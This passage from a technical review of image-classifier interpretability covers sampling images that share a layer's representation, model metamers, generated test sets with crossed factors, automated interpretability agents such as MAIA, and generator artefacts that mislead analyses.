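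Edits that correct a misclassified photograph are less prone to this problem because the caption already contains the right class name. Edits that change a hidden unit also need no new class name. For ordinary class changes, recording the classifier's confidence after the prompt swap and again after optimisation shows how much optimisation added. The cauliflower's rise from 0.02 to 0.99 came almost entirely from optimisation, so comparing the images before and after optimisation reveals more about the classifier than comparing the cauliflower with the original cabbage.

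## Generating images that a layer cannot tell apart

Researchers use latent directions, activation maximisation and counterfactual edits to find changes to an image that affect a response, but they can also look for changes that leave it unaffected. If a layer produces the same numbers for a terrier on a lawn and the same terrier on a beach, the rest of the classifier cannot use the background.

### Sampling at a fixed representation

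Let $f(x)$ be the layer's representation of image $x$, and let $h = f(x_0)$ be its value for a photograph $x_0$. The images that share this representation form the set

$$S(h) = \{x : f(x) = h\}$$

This set is very large late in a network. ResNet-50 takes in 150,528 numbers, and 2,048 remain after the averaging step. The pixels of a typical image can therefore be changed slightly in at least 148,480 independent ways without affecting those 2,048 numbers. Most of the resulting arrays don't look like photographs, so researchers usually sample from $p(x\,|\,h)$, the distribution of natural images restricted to $S(h)$. If ten samples all show a terrier facing left, but on different backgrounds, the layer has kept the breed and pose and discarded the background.

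Features that stay constant across samples are harder to interpret than those that vary. If 90% of natural lawn mower pictures contain grass, ten samples will all show grass about 35% of the time even when the layer records nothing about the ground. Starting from a photograph of a mower on tarmac is a better test. If the samples show grass instead of tarmac, the layer has lost the information about the ground; otherwise, it has kept it.

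### Separating what a layer keeps from what it ignores

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, draw these samples with an invertible network, which can run backwards exactly. The method has four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on images, with encoder $E$ and decoder $D$. Its code $z$, typically of 128 numbers, describes the whole picture, including things the layer ignores.
2. Record the code $z = E(x)$ and the representation $h = f(x)$ for each training image.
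3. Train an invertible network $t$ to convert the code into a list of equal length, $v = t(z\,|\,h)$, by minimising the average of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|t(z\,|\,h)\|^2 - \log\left|\det \frac{\partial t(z\,|\,h)}{\partial z}\right|$$

4. Hold $h$ fixed, draw several $v$ from a standard normal distribution, run the network backwards to get $z = t^{-1}(v\,|\,h)$, and decode each code into an image.

In step 3, the first term pulls $v$ towards zero and the second stops the network from mapping all codes to one point. Together they push $v$ towards the same normal distribution for every $h$. If $v$ reaches that distribution, it is independent of $h$ and contains only the information that $h$ leaves out.

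The network is invertible because each of its blocks can be reversed. A block splits its input into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and replaces $a$ with $a \cdot s(b,h) + m(b,h)$, where $s$ and $m$ are small networks. Since this step leaves $b$ unchanged, one can recover the original $a$ by recomputing $s(b,h)$ and $m(b,h)$, subtracting $m(b,h)$ and dividing by $s(b,h)$. The block then changes $b$ in the same way, using the new $a$.

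For example, if the code $z$ is a single number, and $z$ and $h$ are both standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, the solution is $v = (z - 0.8h)/0.6$. For $h = 1$, the samples are $z = 0.8 + 0.6v$, with mean 0.8 and variance 0.36. The total variance of $z$ is 1, so the representation does not determine 36% of it. Rombach and colleagues use this fraction to measure how much a layer discards.

#### What the samples showed

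One experiment generated 250 samples for each of 100 photographs at several layers of FaceNet, a face-recognition network. The variance between samples grew roughly exponentially with depth, and deeper layers retained less information about pose. Glasses stayed visible in samples from every layer, so FaceNet apparently treats them as part of a person's identity. Tests with edited faces supported this, because changing the glasses or the gender had a particularly large effect on FaceNet's final output.

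The method can also track how a layer changes during training. Rombach and colleagues trained a small classifier on digits with random colours. After 4,000 steps, a late layer's representation explained 38.4% of the variance in background colour and 2.6% of the variance in digit class. After 36,000 steps, it explained 2.8% of the variance in background colour and 36.1% in digit class.

Another test used the layer just before ResNet-50's class scores. Patches of pure texture produced samples showing whole objects of the matching class, while photographs with altered textures produced unrecognisable samples. A ResNet-50 trained on altered textures gave the opposite results. Because the decoder, BigGAN, draws ImageNet objects and could hardly have drawn a bare patch of texture, the contrast between the two classifiers is better evidence than the objects in the samples.

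A decoder without $v$ can draw only one picture for all of $S(h)$, and representing the set with one picture gets harder as the set grows. Such a decoder had an FID of 25.2 on AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, close to the invertible method's 23.6, but on the final class probabilities it had an FID of 352.6, against 27.4. The autoencoder also limits what the samples can show, because an early layer may keep fine detail that a code of 128 numbers cannot hold.

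### A diffusion model conditioned on the representation

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, use a single diffusion model, RCDM, and no autoencoder:

1. The network under study, with its weights fixed, computes $h$ for each training photograph.
2. A denoising network learns to predict the noise in a noisy copy of the photograph, as in Stable Diffusion, but it works on pixels and receives $h$ instead of an encoded prompt.
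3. To make samples, the program holds $h$ fixed and denoises several different arrays of random noise.

A linear layer shrinks $h$ to 512 numbers, which control the normalisation layers throughout the denoising network. The best possible prediction is the average noise over all photographs consistent with both the noisy image and $h$, and a network that always made this prediction would sample from $p(x\,|\,h)$. But each $h$ usually comes with only one training photograph, so the network has to use photographs with similar representations to learn what can vary. Each layer of each network being probed also needs its own diffusion model.

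#### Supervised and self-supervised networks

Bordes and colleagues mainly studied self-supervised networks, which learn without class labels. These networks are trained to give similar representations to altered copies of the same photograph, such as crops and recoloured versions. The training goal applies to the output of a projector, a small network added on top of the main network, which is called the backbone. After training, researchers usually discard the projector and use the 2,048 numbers that the backbone outputs.

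Samples from the backbone's representation closely resembled the original photograph, down to the animal's pose and size. The backbone kept the object's scale, the background's colours and whether the picture was in colour, although the network had been trained to ignore such changes. Samples from the projector varied much more and kept mainly the general content. The invariance that training is meant to produce thus appears mostly in the projector, which researchers discard. This is consistent with the results of linear probes on ImageNet, which were 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate for the backbone than for the projector in all four networks tested.

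A ResNet-50 trained with labels fell between the two. Its samples kept the object's scale and the overall colours but varied in background content and object style. It was also less robust to adversarial changes than the self-supervised backbones. After a small adversarial change to a photograph of a dog, its samples showed lions, while samples from the self-supervised backbones still showed dogs until the change was large enough for people to see.

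### Metamers made from noise

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for members of $S(h)$ without a generator. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a photograph at a chosen stage of a network. To make one, Feather and colleagues start from white noise and use 24,000 gradient steps to reduce

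$$\frac{\|A - A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

where $A$ holds the stage's activations for the photograph and $A'$ those for the changing image.

People sorted metamers of 400 photographs into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. For most networks, metamers from early stages were fully recognisable and looked like the original photographs. Recognition fell with depth in all ten standard networks and came close to chance at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified these images as they had the photographs.

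Training without labels made little difference. Some self-supervised networks had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but recognition again approached chance at the end of the network. Training on altered textures did not help either, although Rombach and colleagues' samples suggest that it changes what ResNet-50 relies on. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading images to the training set, made metamers considerably more recognisable, but those from late stages were still harder to recognise than photographs.

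Other networks also failed to recognise most late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Much of what this network ignores is therefore peculiar to it, and object recognition does not require ignoring it. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation. In that paper, late-layer metamers of single networks were again unrecognisable, but images optimised to match several convolutional networks at once could look natural.

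### Why the two methods give opposite impressions

Bordes et al. and Feather et al. both examined ResNet-50 networks trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method. Judging by Bordes et al.'s diffusion samples, the late representation seems to retain almost the whole photograph, but Feather et al.'s metamers suggest that it retains hardly anything a person would recognise.

An "image" of two numbers shows how both can be right. Suppose the two numbers are equal in every natural image, and the layer's output $h$ is their sum. For the natural image $(1, 1)$, $h$ is 2. A search with a perfect natural-image prior finds only $(1, 1)$, so the layer seems to have discarded nothing. Gradient descent from the noise image $(5, -5)$ raises both numbers equally until their sum is 2, and stops at $(6, -4)$, which looks nothing like the original. The sum doesn't depend on the difference between the two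 numbers, so gradient descent leaves that part of the noise unchanged.

The samples test whether the layer separates natural images from one another, and the metamers whether it separates them from all other images. Feather and colleagues left out natural-image priors because these would hide the differences they wanted to measure between networks and people. Like fooling images, metamers matter most if someone can tamper with the input, but they also matter if researchers use the classifier as a model of human vision. Neither method samples all of $S(h)$ evenly, so the layer may still ignore a feature that stays the same across a handful of metamers.

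A prior can also make the match worse. When Feather and colleagues added a penalty for rough images, people recognised more of AlexNet's metamers, but the metamers' activations tended to match those of the original images less closely. With the strongest penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers from the first layer matched closely enough to use.

### The match-back check

Samples reveal what a layer ignores only if they really share its representation. The necessary check is to pass every sample $x'$ back through the classifier and compare its distance from $h$ with the distance between unrelated photographs $x_i$ and $x_j$:

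$$r = \frac{\|f(x') - h\|}{\operatorname{median}\,\|f(x_i) - f(x_j)\|}$$

A ratio near 0 means a close match, and a ratio near 1 means the sample is no closer than a random photograph. Distances to photographs of the same class and to the nearest real photograph are also useful. For example, if a sample is 12 units from $h$ and unrelated photographs are 40 units apart, $r$ is 0.3, which is low. But if another real photograph is only 10 units from $h$, the layer separates the original from the sample more clearly than it separates the original from that photograph.

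Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if it matched better than a million random pairs on three measures and received the same class as the original. Bordes and colleagues ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by their closeness to each sample, with 1 being the closest. The original photograph's average rank was between 1.00 and 1.16 for four self-supervised networks and 5.65 for the supervised one. They attribute the difference to supervised training, which packs photographs of a class so closely together that a small error can change the nearest neighbour. The supervised samples may therefore vary partly because they match the original less exactly, not only because the layer has discarded more information.

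#### A recent case where the check matters

In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) applied the idea to ResNet-50 and two newer ImageNet classifiers, the convolutional ConvNeXt and the transformer SwinV2. They conditioned a small version of Stable Diffusion on the output of the last layer before averaging, using either the full grid or its average. The table shows the median position-by-position cosine similarity between the original and regenerated grids, and how often the classifier's top class stayed the same.

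| Classifier | Conditioned on | Similarity | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Full grid | 0.40 | 63% |
| ConvNeXt | Full grid | 0.61 | 76% |
| SwinV2 | Full grid | 0.57 | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | Average | 0.09 | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | Average | 0.18 | 18% |
| SwinV2 | Average | 0.14 | 23% |

The similarities for the average are low partly because the generator never received the positions. ResNet-50 computes its class scores from the average alone, so every sample with exactly the right average would keep its top class. At least 78% of the samples therefore lie outside $S(h)$, and their variety is poor evidence of what averaging discards. Neukirch and colleagues likewise call such samples unreliable for studying a classifier's structure.

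Even for the full grid, getting the same top class is weak evidence of a match. When the same generator was given only the class name in a prompt, ResNet-50 recognised the intended class in 68% of the images, slightly more than the 63% for images made from its own features. ResNet-50 repeated its original prediction more often on images made from SwinV2's features (77%). The similarity of 0.40 is hard to judge without a figure for unrelated photographs, which cannot be below zero because ResNet-50's activations at this layer are never negative.

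The comparison should use real images rather than $h$ with random noise added. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added noise to the activations of VGG19, an older convolutional network, and searched for the image that best matched the result. In the lower and middle layers, they recovered the photograph accurately even when the noisy activations were at a correlation distance of 0.7 from the originals. Much of that noise probably points in directions that no image can produce, so the search cannot reproduce it. The same distance means something different for a generated image, because its activations come from an actual image.

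Nearly all these matches are approximate, and later layers can magnify small differences. Exact matches occur before the first layer. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) identifies visually different images that become identical when software shrinks them for a vision-language model, even though the correct answers to a question about them differ. For example, averaging blocks of pixels removes any difference that doesn't change the averages.

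### Applications to other current networks

*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs images from the features of SigLIP and SigLIP2, two related families of vision encoder with different training objectives. Encoders trained partly on image-based tasks kept significantly more image information than those trained only to match images with text. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) compares photographs that have similar features in a more recent encoder. Photographs with similar shallow features shared colours and textures, while those with similar deep features more often shared a class.

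In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) held a single unit's activation steady instead of a whole layer's. Their method starts from an image that strongly excites the unit, then searches a generator's codes, without gradients, for images that keep the activation while changing an earlier representation as much as possible. For ResNet-50's class scores, changing the pixels this way mainly affected brightness and contrast, changing a middle layer affected texture, and changing a deep layer affected pose. The activation was only loosely preserved, falling by 34% on average in a test that changed the pixels for 77 units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

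People recognised the standard network's images more easily when the search changed features in deeper layers. The adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognise, so its advantage over the standard network shrank. Tausani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes a network's tolerance of pixel changes more human-like, but not its tolerance of changes in deep features.

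Shared representations can also reveal a practical fault. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) reports medical images with very different content but nearly the same representation, and pairs that look identical to people but have clearly different representations. A method that samples only natural images at a fixed $h$ could miss the first problem because finding it may require small pixel changes that the generator would never produce, and the second because the two images in each pair have different values of $h$.

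## Generating controlled test sets from text prompts

The simplest way to obtain a test image is to describe it to a text-to-image model. The model can draw a lawn mower on tarmac at dusk without a latent direction or a starting photograph, and a program can write thousands of such prompts from a template. A researcher can therefore plan the prompts as an experiment in which each feature of the scene varies independently.

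### Crossing the factors

The researcher chooses the features to vary, called factors, and a few values for each. Common factors are the object, the background, the style and the viewpoint. A template such as "a [style] of a [object] in [background]" gives one prompt for each combination of values, called a cell. The generator draws several images per cell from different starting noise. With 10 objects, 8 backgrounds and 5 styles, there are 400 cells, and 20 images per cell makes a test set of 8,000 images. At the 1.95 seconds per image that Maryam and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion, the set takes 4.3 hours to generate.

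In a crossed design, every object appears on every background equally often, so accuracy on grass no longer depends on which objects usually appear on grass. Each image also counts towards several averages, such as those for its object and its background. With 1,000 images per background, an accuracy of 80% on one background has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

Accuracy estimates for single cells are much less certain. With 20 images and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 9 percentage points. If a classifier is right 95% of the time in every cell, about six of the 400 cells will score 80% or lower by chance. A low-scoring cell therefore needs to be retested on new images before it counts as a failure.

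### Splitting the variance of a layer

A classifier can label all 8,000 images correctly even though the activations in one of its layers depend heavily on the background. Analysis of variance measures this dependence. Let $a_{obsk}$ be a unit's value for image $k$ with object $o$, background $b$ and style $s$. It splits into

$$a_{obsk} = \mu + \alpha_o + \beta_b + \gamma_s + (\alpha\beta)_{ob} + (\alpha\gamma)_{os} + (\beta\gamma)_{bs} + (\alpha\beta\gamma)_{obs} + \varepsilon_{obsk}$$

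Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, and $\beta_b$ is the difference between the mean for background $b$ and $\mu$. The interaction $(\alpha\beta)_{ob}$ is whatever remains of the mean for object $o$ on background $b$ after subtracting $\mu$, $\alpha_o$ and $\beta_b$. The last term is the difference between an image and the mean of its cell. When all cells have the same number of images, the sums of squares of these parts add up to the total, so each part has a definite share. For the background, the share over a whole layer is

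$$\eta_B^2 = \frac{\sum_u 1000\sum_b \beta_{b,u}^2}{\sum_u \sum_{o,b,s,k} (a_{obsk,u}-\mu_u)^2}$$

where $u$ runs over the layer's units. Units with a large range dominate this sum unless the researcher first divides each unit's values by their standard deviation.

Two invented units show how to read the shares. The table ignores variation within cells, which would reduce all of them.

| Unit | Mower, grass | Mower, tarmac | Bench, grass | Bench, tarmac | Object | Background | Interaction |
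|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| B | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Unit A responds mainly to grass, regardless of what is on it. Unit B's activation rises only for a mower on grass, and testing one factor at a time could easily miss this combination.

Even a unit that ignores all three factors gets small shares by chance. In the design with 8,000 images, its expected share is about 0.1% for the background and 3.2% for the three-way interaction. The shares also depend on the values chosen for each factor, since eight kinds of lawn will produce less variation than eight very different places. The shares are most useful for comparing layers or classifiers on the same images.

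### When the image does not show the prompted class

A generated image takes its label from the prompt, but the generator sometimes draws something else. Suppose a share $e$ of the images does not show the prompted class. If the classifier has accuracy $A$ on the correct images and gives the prompted label to a share $c$ of the others, the measured accuracy is

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-e)A + ec$$

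If 10% of the images do not show the prompted class, a classifier that is always right scores 90%, because its correct answers on those images are marked wrong. Comparisons between cells become less reliable when the generator's error rate varies between them. If the generator fails on 2% of plates on tables and 15% of plates in snow, a perfect classifier will appear 13 points less accurate in snow.

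A set containing only the classifier's failures has a higher share of label errors than the full test set. Suppose 800 of 8,000 generated images do not show the prompted class, and the classifier is right on 95% of the other 7,200. It makes 360 real mistakes. If its output also differs from the prompted class on all 800 mislabeled images, there are 1,160 apparent failures, and 69% of them are due to the generator.

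Label errors also distort the variance shares. If 10% of the images for each object show something else, and the activations for those images average to the overall mean, the differences between object means shrink by 10% and the sum of squares for the object factor shrinks by 19%.

People can check the labels, but they make mistakes too. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured an error rate of about 13% among Mechanical Turk raters. At that rate, if 100 of 10,000 images contain a rare concept, a single rater will correctly mark about 87 of them and wrongly mark about 1,287 others. Only about 6% of the marked images will contain the concept, so checking labels for rare concepts requires several ratings per image.

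### Why one word changes more than one thing

A text-to-image model learns which pictures go with which captions, so changing a word in the prompt also changes whatever usually accompanies that word in captioned pictures. The new word can affect the whole image through cross-attention, so the object itself may move or change shape even with the same starting noise.

Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) give an extreme example in *Dataset Interfaces*. They prompted Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet classifier was right on only 2% of the images. The main problem was the missing food, not the grass. Plates in ImageNet photographs usually have food on them, but Stable Diffusion nearly always drew them empty, even when the prompt did not mention grass. Accuracy was also low on images from the prompt "a photo of a plate", so testing the classifier on those would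 have revealed the mismatch.

Vendrow and colleagues corrected this with textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for a class by adjusting a single vector so that prompts containing it fit the class's training photographs. The diffusion model's weights stay fixed. The learned word is a soft prompt like DiffExplainer's, but fitted to photographs instead of a unit. With the learned word for "plate", accuracy was 90% on plain images, 75% on plates in the grass and 6% on empty plates. Photographs they took of real plates, with and without food, on a table and in the grass, confirmed that emptiness caused the failure. However, a learned word carries over the associations in the classifier's dataset, as does a generator trained on that dataset.

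They then built a test set with 23 changes to the scene, including snow, dusk and pencil sketch, and used CLIP to discard images that did not match the class or the change. The filter kept 92.6% of the plain images but only 29.9% of those that added a person. To keep 20 images with an added person, a researcher would have to generate about 67. The threshold for the class was strict enough to reject a fifth of real ImageNet photographs, so the filter probably removed good but unusual images along with the bad ones. The real photographs covered only the plate example, not the 23 changes.

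#### Editing the caption of a photograph

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) limit unwanted changes in *LANCE* by starting from a real photograph:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph.
2. A language model changes one part of the caption: the subject, the object, an adjective, the background or the medium, such as photograph or painting.
3. Stable Diffusion redraws the photograph with the new caption, using null-text inversion and the original attention maps, as in DiG-IN.
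4. Filters drop caption edits that are too close to the class name, and images in which CLIP does not detect the intended change.

The researchers used 50 photographs from each of 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers rely heavily on context, and obtained about 780 edited images. Fifteen people judged a sample of 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95%. The last column of the table shows the original accuracy multiplied by 0.95, which is roughly the accuracy we would expect if label errors were the only cause of the drop.

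| Classifier | Original | Reconstructed | Edited | Label errors alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% | 75.9% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% | 53.4% |

Accuracy on the reconstructions shows that inversion did not cause the drop. Label errors could account for all of ConvNeXt's drop and about two-thirds of ResNet-50's, but the error rate is a rough estimate from a sample of 50.

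Individual edits are more informative than the averages. For instance, replacing huskies with schnauzers stopped ResNet-50 from recognising a dog sled. Prabhu and colleagues note that another dataset supports some of their findings, such as the classifier's use of background colour to recognise howler monkeys, but they did not stage such scenes with real objects. Even when the edit started from a photograph, changing one word sometimes changed more of the image than intended. Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also altered the person's apparent gender and build, and changing "people" to "athletes" altered apparent race.

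### Keeping only the hardest images

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) designed *ImageNet-D* to be difficult. They used Stable Diffusion to generate images combining 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, changing one of these at a time. A version of CLIP classified 94% to 96% of these images correctly, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs, so unusual backgrounds, textures or materials alone rarely confused it.

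The researchers then kept only images that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all misclassified. Graduate students checked these, and 679 Mechanical Turk workers checked a sample, with 91% agreement. The workers could accept an image if they recognised the object or if the object could serve the same purpose. The final set has 4,835 images.

ResNet-101 scored 68% on ImageNet and 13% on ImageNet-D. Most of that gap may come from how the ImageNet-D images were selected. When Zhang and colleagues selected real ImageNet photographs in the same way, three other models scored lower on them than on the generated images.

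| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Selected ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which answer questions about images, had to choose between the correct class and the incorrect class that CLIP had scored highest. LLaVA scored about 50% on ImageNet-D, roughly the same as random guessing.

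These comparisons did not include real photographs of the same objects in the same settings, so they don't show whether a particular failure would also occur with real photographs. A training experiment gives some indirect evidence that the variation in the generated images is relevant to photographs. Adding 111,098 generated images to a ResNet-18's training data raised its accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs with controlled backgrounds, by 4.6 points. Adding the same number of extra ImageNet photographs raised it by 3.3 points.

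### Searching for rare combinations

Some failures appear only when several factors change together. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) varied the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background in prompts for a minivan. Testing all 18,720 combinations with 16 images each would take 299,520 images. They instead used combinatorial testing, the technique behind CIT4DNN, to cover every combination of values for any three factors with 1,230 prompts, or 19,680 images.

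One of the worst prompts asked for the rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. The classifier ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of 1,000 such images "snowplow", although changing one factor at a time did not mislead it. Metzen and colleagues also split the variance of the predicted class probabilities, rather than that of a layer's activations, and needed at least three factors together to explain most of the variance for "snowplow".

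The method gives the word "minivan" extra weight in the prompt and ranks the combinations by the median probability over the 16 images, rather than filtering the images. A few bad images hardly affect the median, but if most of the images for a prompt show the wrong class, the method will still report a false failure.

Two checks suggest that the snowplow error is genuine. On the same generated images, VGG16 predicted "snowplow" 25% of the time and ConvNeXt-B only 1%, so most of the images must have shown a recognisable minivan. The researchers also picked 16 real photographs from LAION-5B that matched the prompt. ConvNeXt-B labelled six of them "snowplow", and VGG16 and ResNet-50 each labelled eight that way. ConvNeXt-B's error rate on the photographs was therefore 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 65%, so the generated images were a poor guide to how often it makes this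 error. However, the photographs were hand-picked and may not be typical.

Explicit prompts were needed to generate rare combinations. Among 40,000 images from the prompt "An image of a car", the rarest of 100 combinations of colour, background and car type made up less than 0.01%. When the prompts named each combination in turn, every combination made up at least 0.5% of the images. In a separate test, Stable Diffusion 1.5 led to much better detection of errors planted in a CLIP-based classifier than two newer versions did, probably because it followed the prompts more faithfully.

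### What a prompt cannot express

Prompts can vary only what words can describe and the generator can draw. It is hard to specify an exact layout or a 10-degree turn of the head in words, whereas moving along a latent direction can at least change pose in small steps. Class names can also be too broad as prompts. Vendrow and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion drew a different kind of wolf from the one in ImageNet's photographs, and drew arch bridges without their typical columns.

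A learned word or a map of the scene's layout can supply some of what the text leaves out. Neither helps if the generator cannot draw a certain group of people or objects at all. Metzen and colleagues warn that their search would then miss any errors the classifier makes on that group.

### Automated experiments on units

With a hidden unit, the researcher may not know which factors to vary. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) built MAIA, which they present in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, to find them automatically. It is a program in which a vision-language model, GPT-4V, writes code, runs it and uses the results to plan the next experiment. A typical run has four steps:

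1. Retrieve the 15 ImageNet validation images that activate the unit most.
2. Propose what the unit responds to.
3. Generate images from prompts, or edit existing ones, to vary the proposed feature.
4. Measure the unit's response and revise the proposal, repeating the experiments until one description fits.

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes an experiment in which adding a bow tie to a picture of a face raised the unit's response. To reduce confirmation bias, MAIA can have a separate instance of GPT-4V describe the images without access to earlier results. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from too few images.

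#### Scoring the descriptions

MAIA was tested on 100 units in each of three networks. Nobody knows the correct description of a real unit, so each description was judged by how well it predicted the unit's response to new images. GPT-4 turned each description into prompts for seven images that should excite the unit and seven that should not. A second instance of GPT-4 then matched every description to the prompts that fitted it best and worst. MAIA's descriptions predicted responses better than those of MILAN, an earlier method that describes only the photographs that activate a unit most, and were often as good as those of human experts with the same tools.

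The team also built synthetic units with known selectivity. For each unit, a detector checks the image for a concept defined by a text description, and the unit's value is the probability that the concept is present. MAIA again beat MILAN and came close to the human experts. An earlier benchmark, FIND, used functions with known behaviour. Automated agents failed to describe almost half of them accurately, according to MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*. Synthetic units like MAIA's are easier than real ones in one respect, because each is certain to have a description in words.

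#### Testing the conclusion on new images

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, MAIA's successor, which adds a test of the final answer. Once SAIA has a conclusion, such as "teddy bears score higher in educational settings", it generates new images with and without that attribute. If the scores for the two sets do not differ enough, it starts another round of experiments, up to a limit of ten. Most runs stopped after two to four rounds.

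The researchers built 130 models with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector whose score drops when the bird is not on a beach. GPT-4 compared descriptions of these dependencies with the planted rule and chose SAIA's over those of three alternatives, including MAIA, about 60% of the time, a modest lead over the 50% expected if the descriptions were equally good.

The gap was clearer on ten further models with two planted attributes each. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five models that required both, but in only one of the five where either was enough. MAIA never found both. Li and colleagues suggest that the search tends to stop after finding one sufficient attribute. They also warn that poor images limit SAIA on rare concepts, and that the language model's priors can narrow the range of hypotheses it tests.

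Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a fixed procedure instead of an agent in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. They group the photographs that most activate a unit, match each group to phrases from a list, and generate images from each phrase. For one ResNet-18 unit, "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" 0.26, although both phrases came from highly activating photographs. On ResNet-50, the average rate was 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Some of this lead probably comes from selection, because the procedure discards phrases that fail on generated images and the final score also uses generated images.

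A high activation rate also does not show what else excites the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore asked people to label photographs from across the unit's range of responses, and measured how well each description correlated with the activations. Linear Explanations, a method that describes a unit as a weighted sum such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, outperformed recent methods based on language models, including MAIA. Experiments with generated images may therefore establish one cause of a response but describe the unit incompletely.

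Newer projects extend the approach to other kinds of unit. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives a MAIA-style agent 25 rounds to label a sparse-autoencoder feature, and *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies automated proposals and tests to computer models of neurons in the monkey visual system.

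## How generator artefacts are mistaken for classifier behaviour

A generator may leave something out, add something or draw the wrong object. These artefacts can produce or hide a response in the classifier, but a researcher who compares generated images usually attributes a change in a unit's value to the feature that was meant to vary.

| Artefact | False conclusion | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
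| Missing content | The unit ignores something | The unit varies on photographs but not on generated images |
| Entangled attributes | The intended attribute caused the response | The response appears only where a second attribute also changed |
| Default content | The unit prefers a certain background | The same background appears in images made without the unit |
| Decoding traces | An edit changed the unit | The unit changes when a photograph is merely encoded and decoded |
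| Hidden signals | A visible feature drives the unit | Slight noise or JPEG compression removes the effect |
| Invalid or relabelled images | The classifier made a mistake | People reject the image or agree with the classifier |
| Added text guidance | The unit detects what the prompt names | The subject changes but the unit's value does not |

### Content the generator never draws

Suppose a unit in a scene classifier outputs 8 when a large human figure stands in front of a church, and 1 otherwise. If the generator never draws people, the unit outputs 1 for every image and seems not to respond to the scene. The effect is milder if the generator draws people too rarely. If people appear in 10% of photographs but only 1% of generated images, the variance they add to the unit's output falls from 4.41 in the photographs to 0.49 in the generated images.

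Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, measured such omissions by comparing 10,000 generated scenes with 10,000 photographs. A segmentation network assigned each pixel to one of 336 object classes, which gave the area of each class in each image. The researchers summarised the differences as a single distance:

$$\|\mu_g-\mu_t\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_t-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big)$$

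Here $\mu_g$ and $\mu_t$ are the mean areas in the generated and training images, and $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the covariances. For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for an early GAN called WGAN-GP, 85.2 for PGGAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two samples of real bedroom photographs were 5.57 apart, so even StyleGAN's distance was about four times what sampling alone would produce. StyleGAN's bedrooms had too few doors, wardrobes and people, and images from a PGGAN trained on churches had too few people, cars and fences.

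A small area could also mean that the generator draws an object too badly for the segmentation network to recognise. To check this, Bau and colleagues looked for the closest match to a real photograph among the images PGGAN could generate. Inverting the whole generator failed, so they inverted only its later layers. These layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, so if they cannot reproduce something, neither can the whole generator. The method reconstructed PGGAN's own images almost perfectly. In reconstructions of photographs, however, large human figures disappeared and left a plausible scene, so a researcher who looked only at the generated images would see no sign that anything was missing.

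Newer generators have similar gaps. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares how often concepts appear in natural images and in the output of four popular generators. Bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents were among the concepts that appeared too rarely in the generated images. Missing content can also make an edit fail. In the StylEx retina experiment, the generator could not draw signs of disease, so the classifier appeared not to respond to any attribute.

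### Attributes that change together

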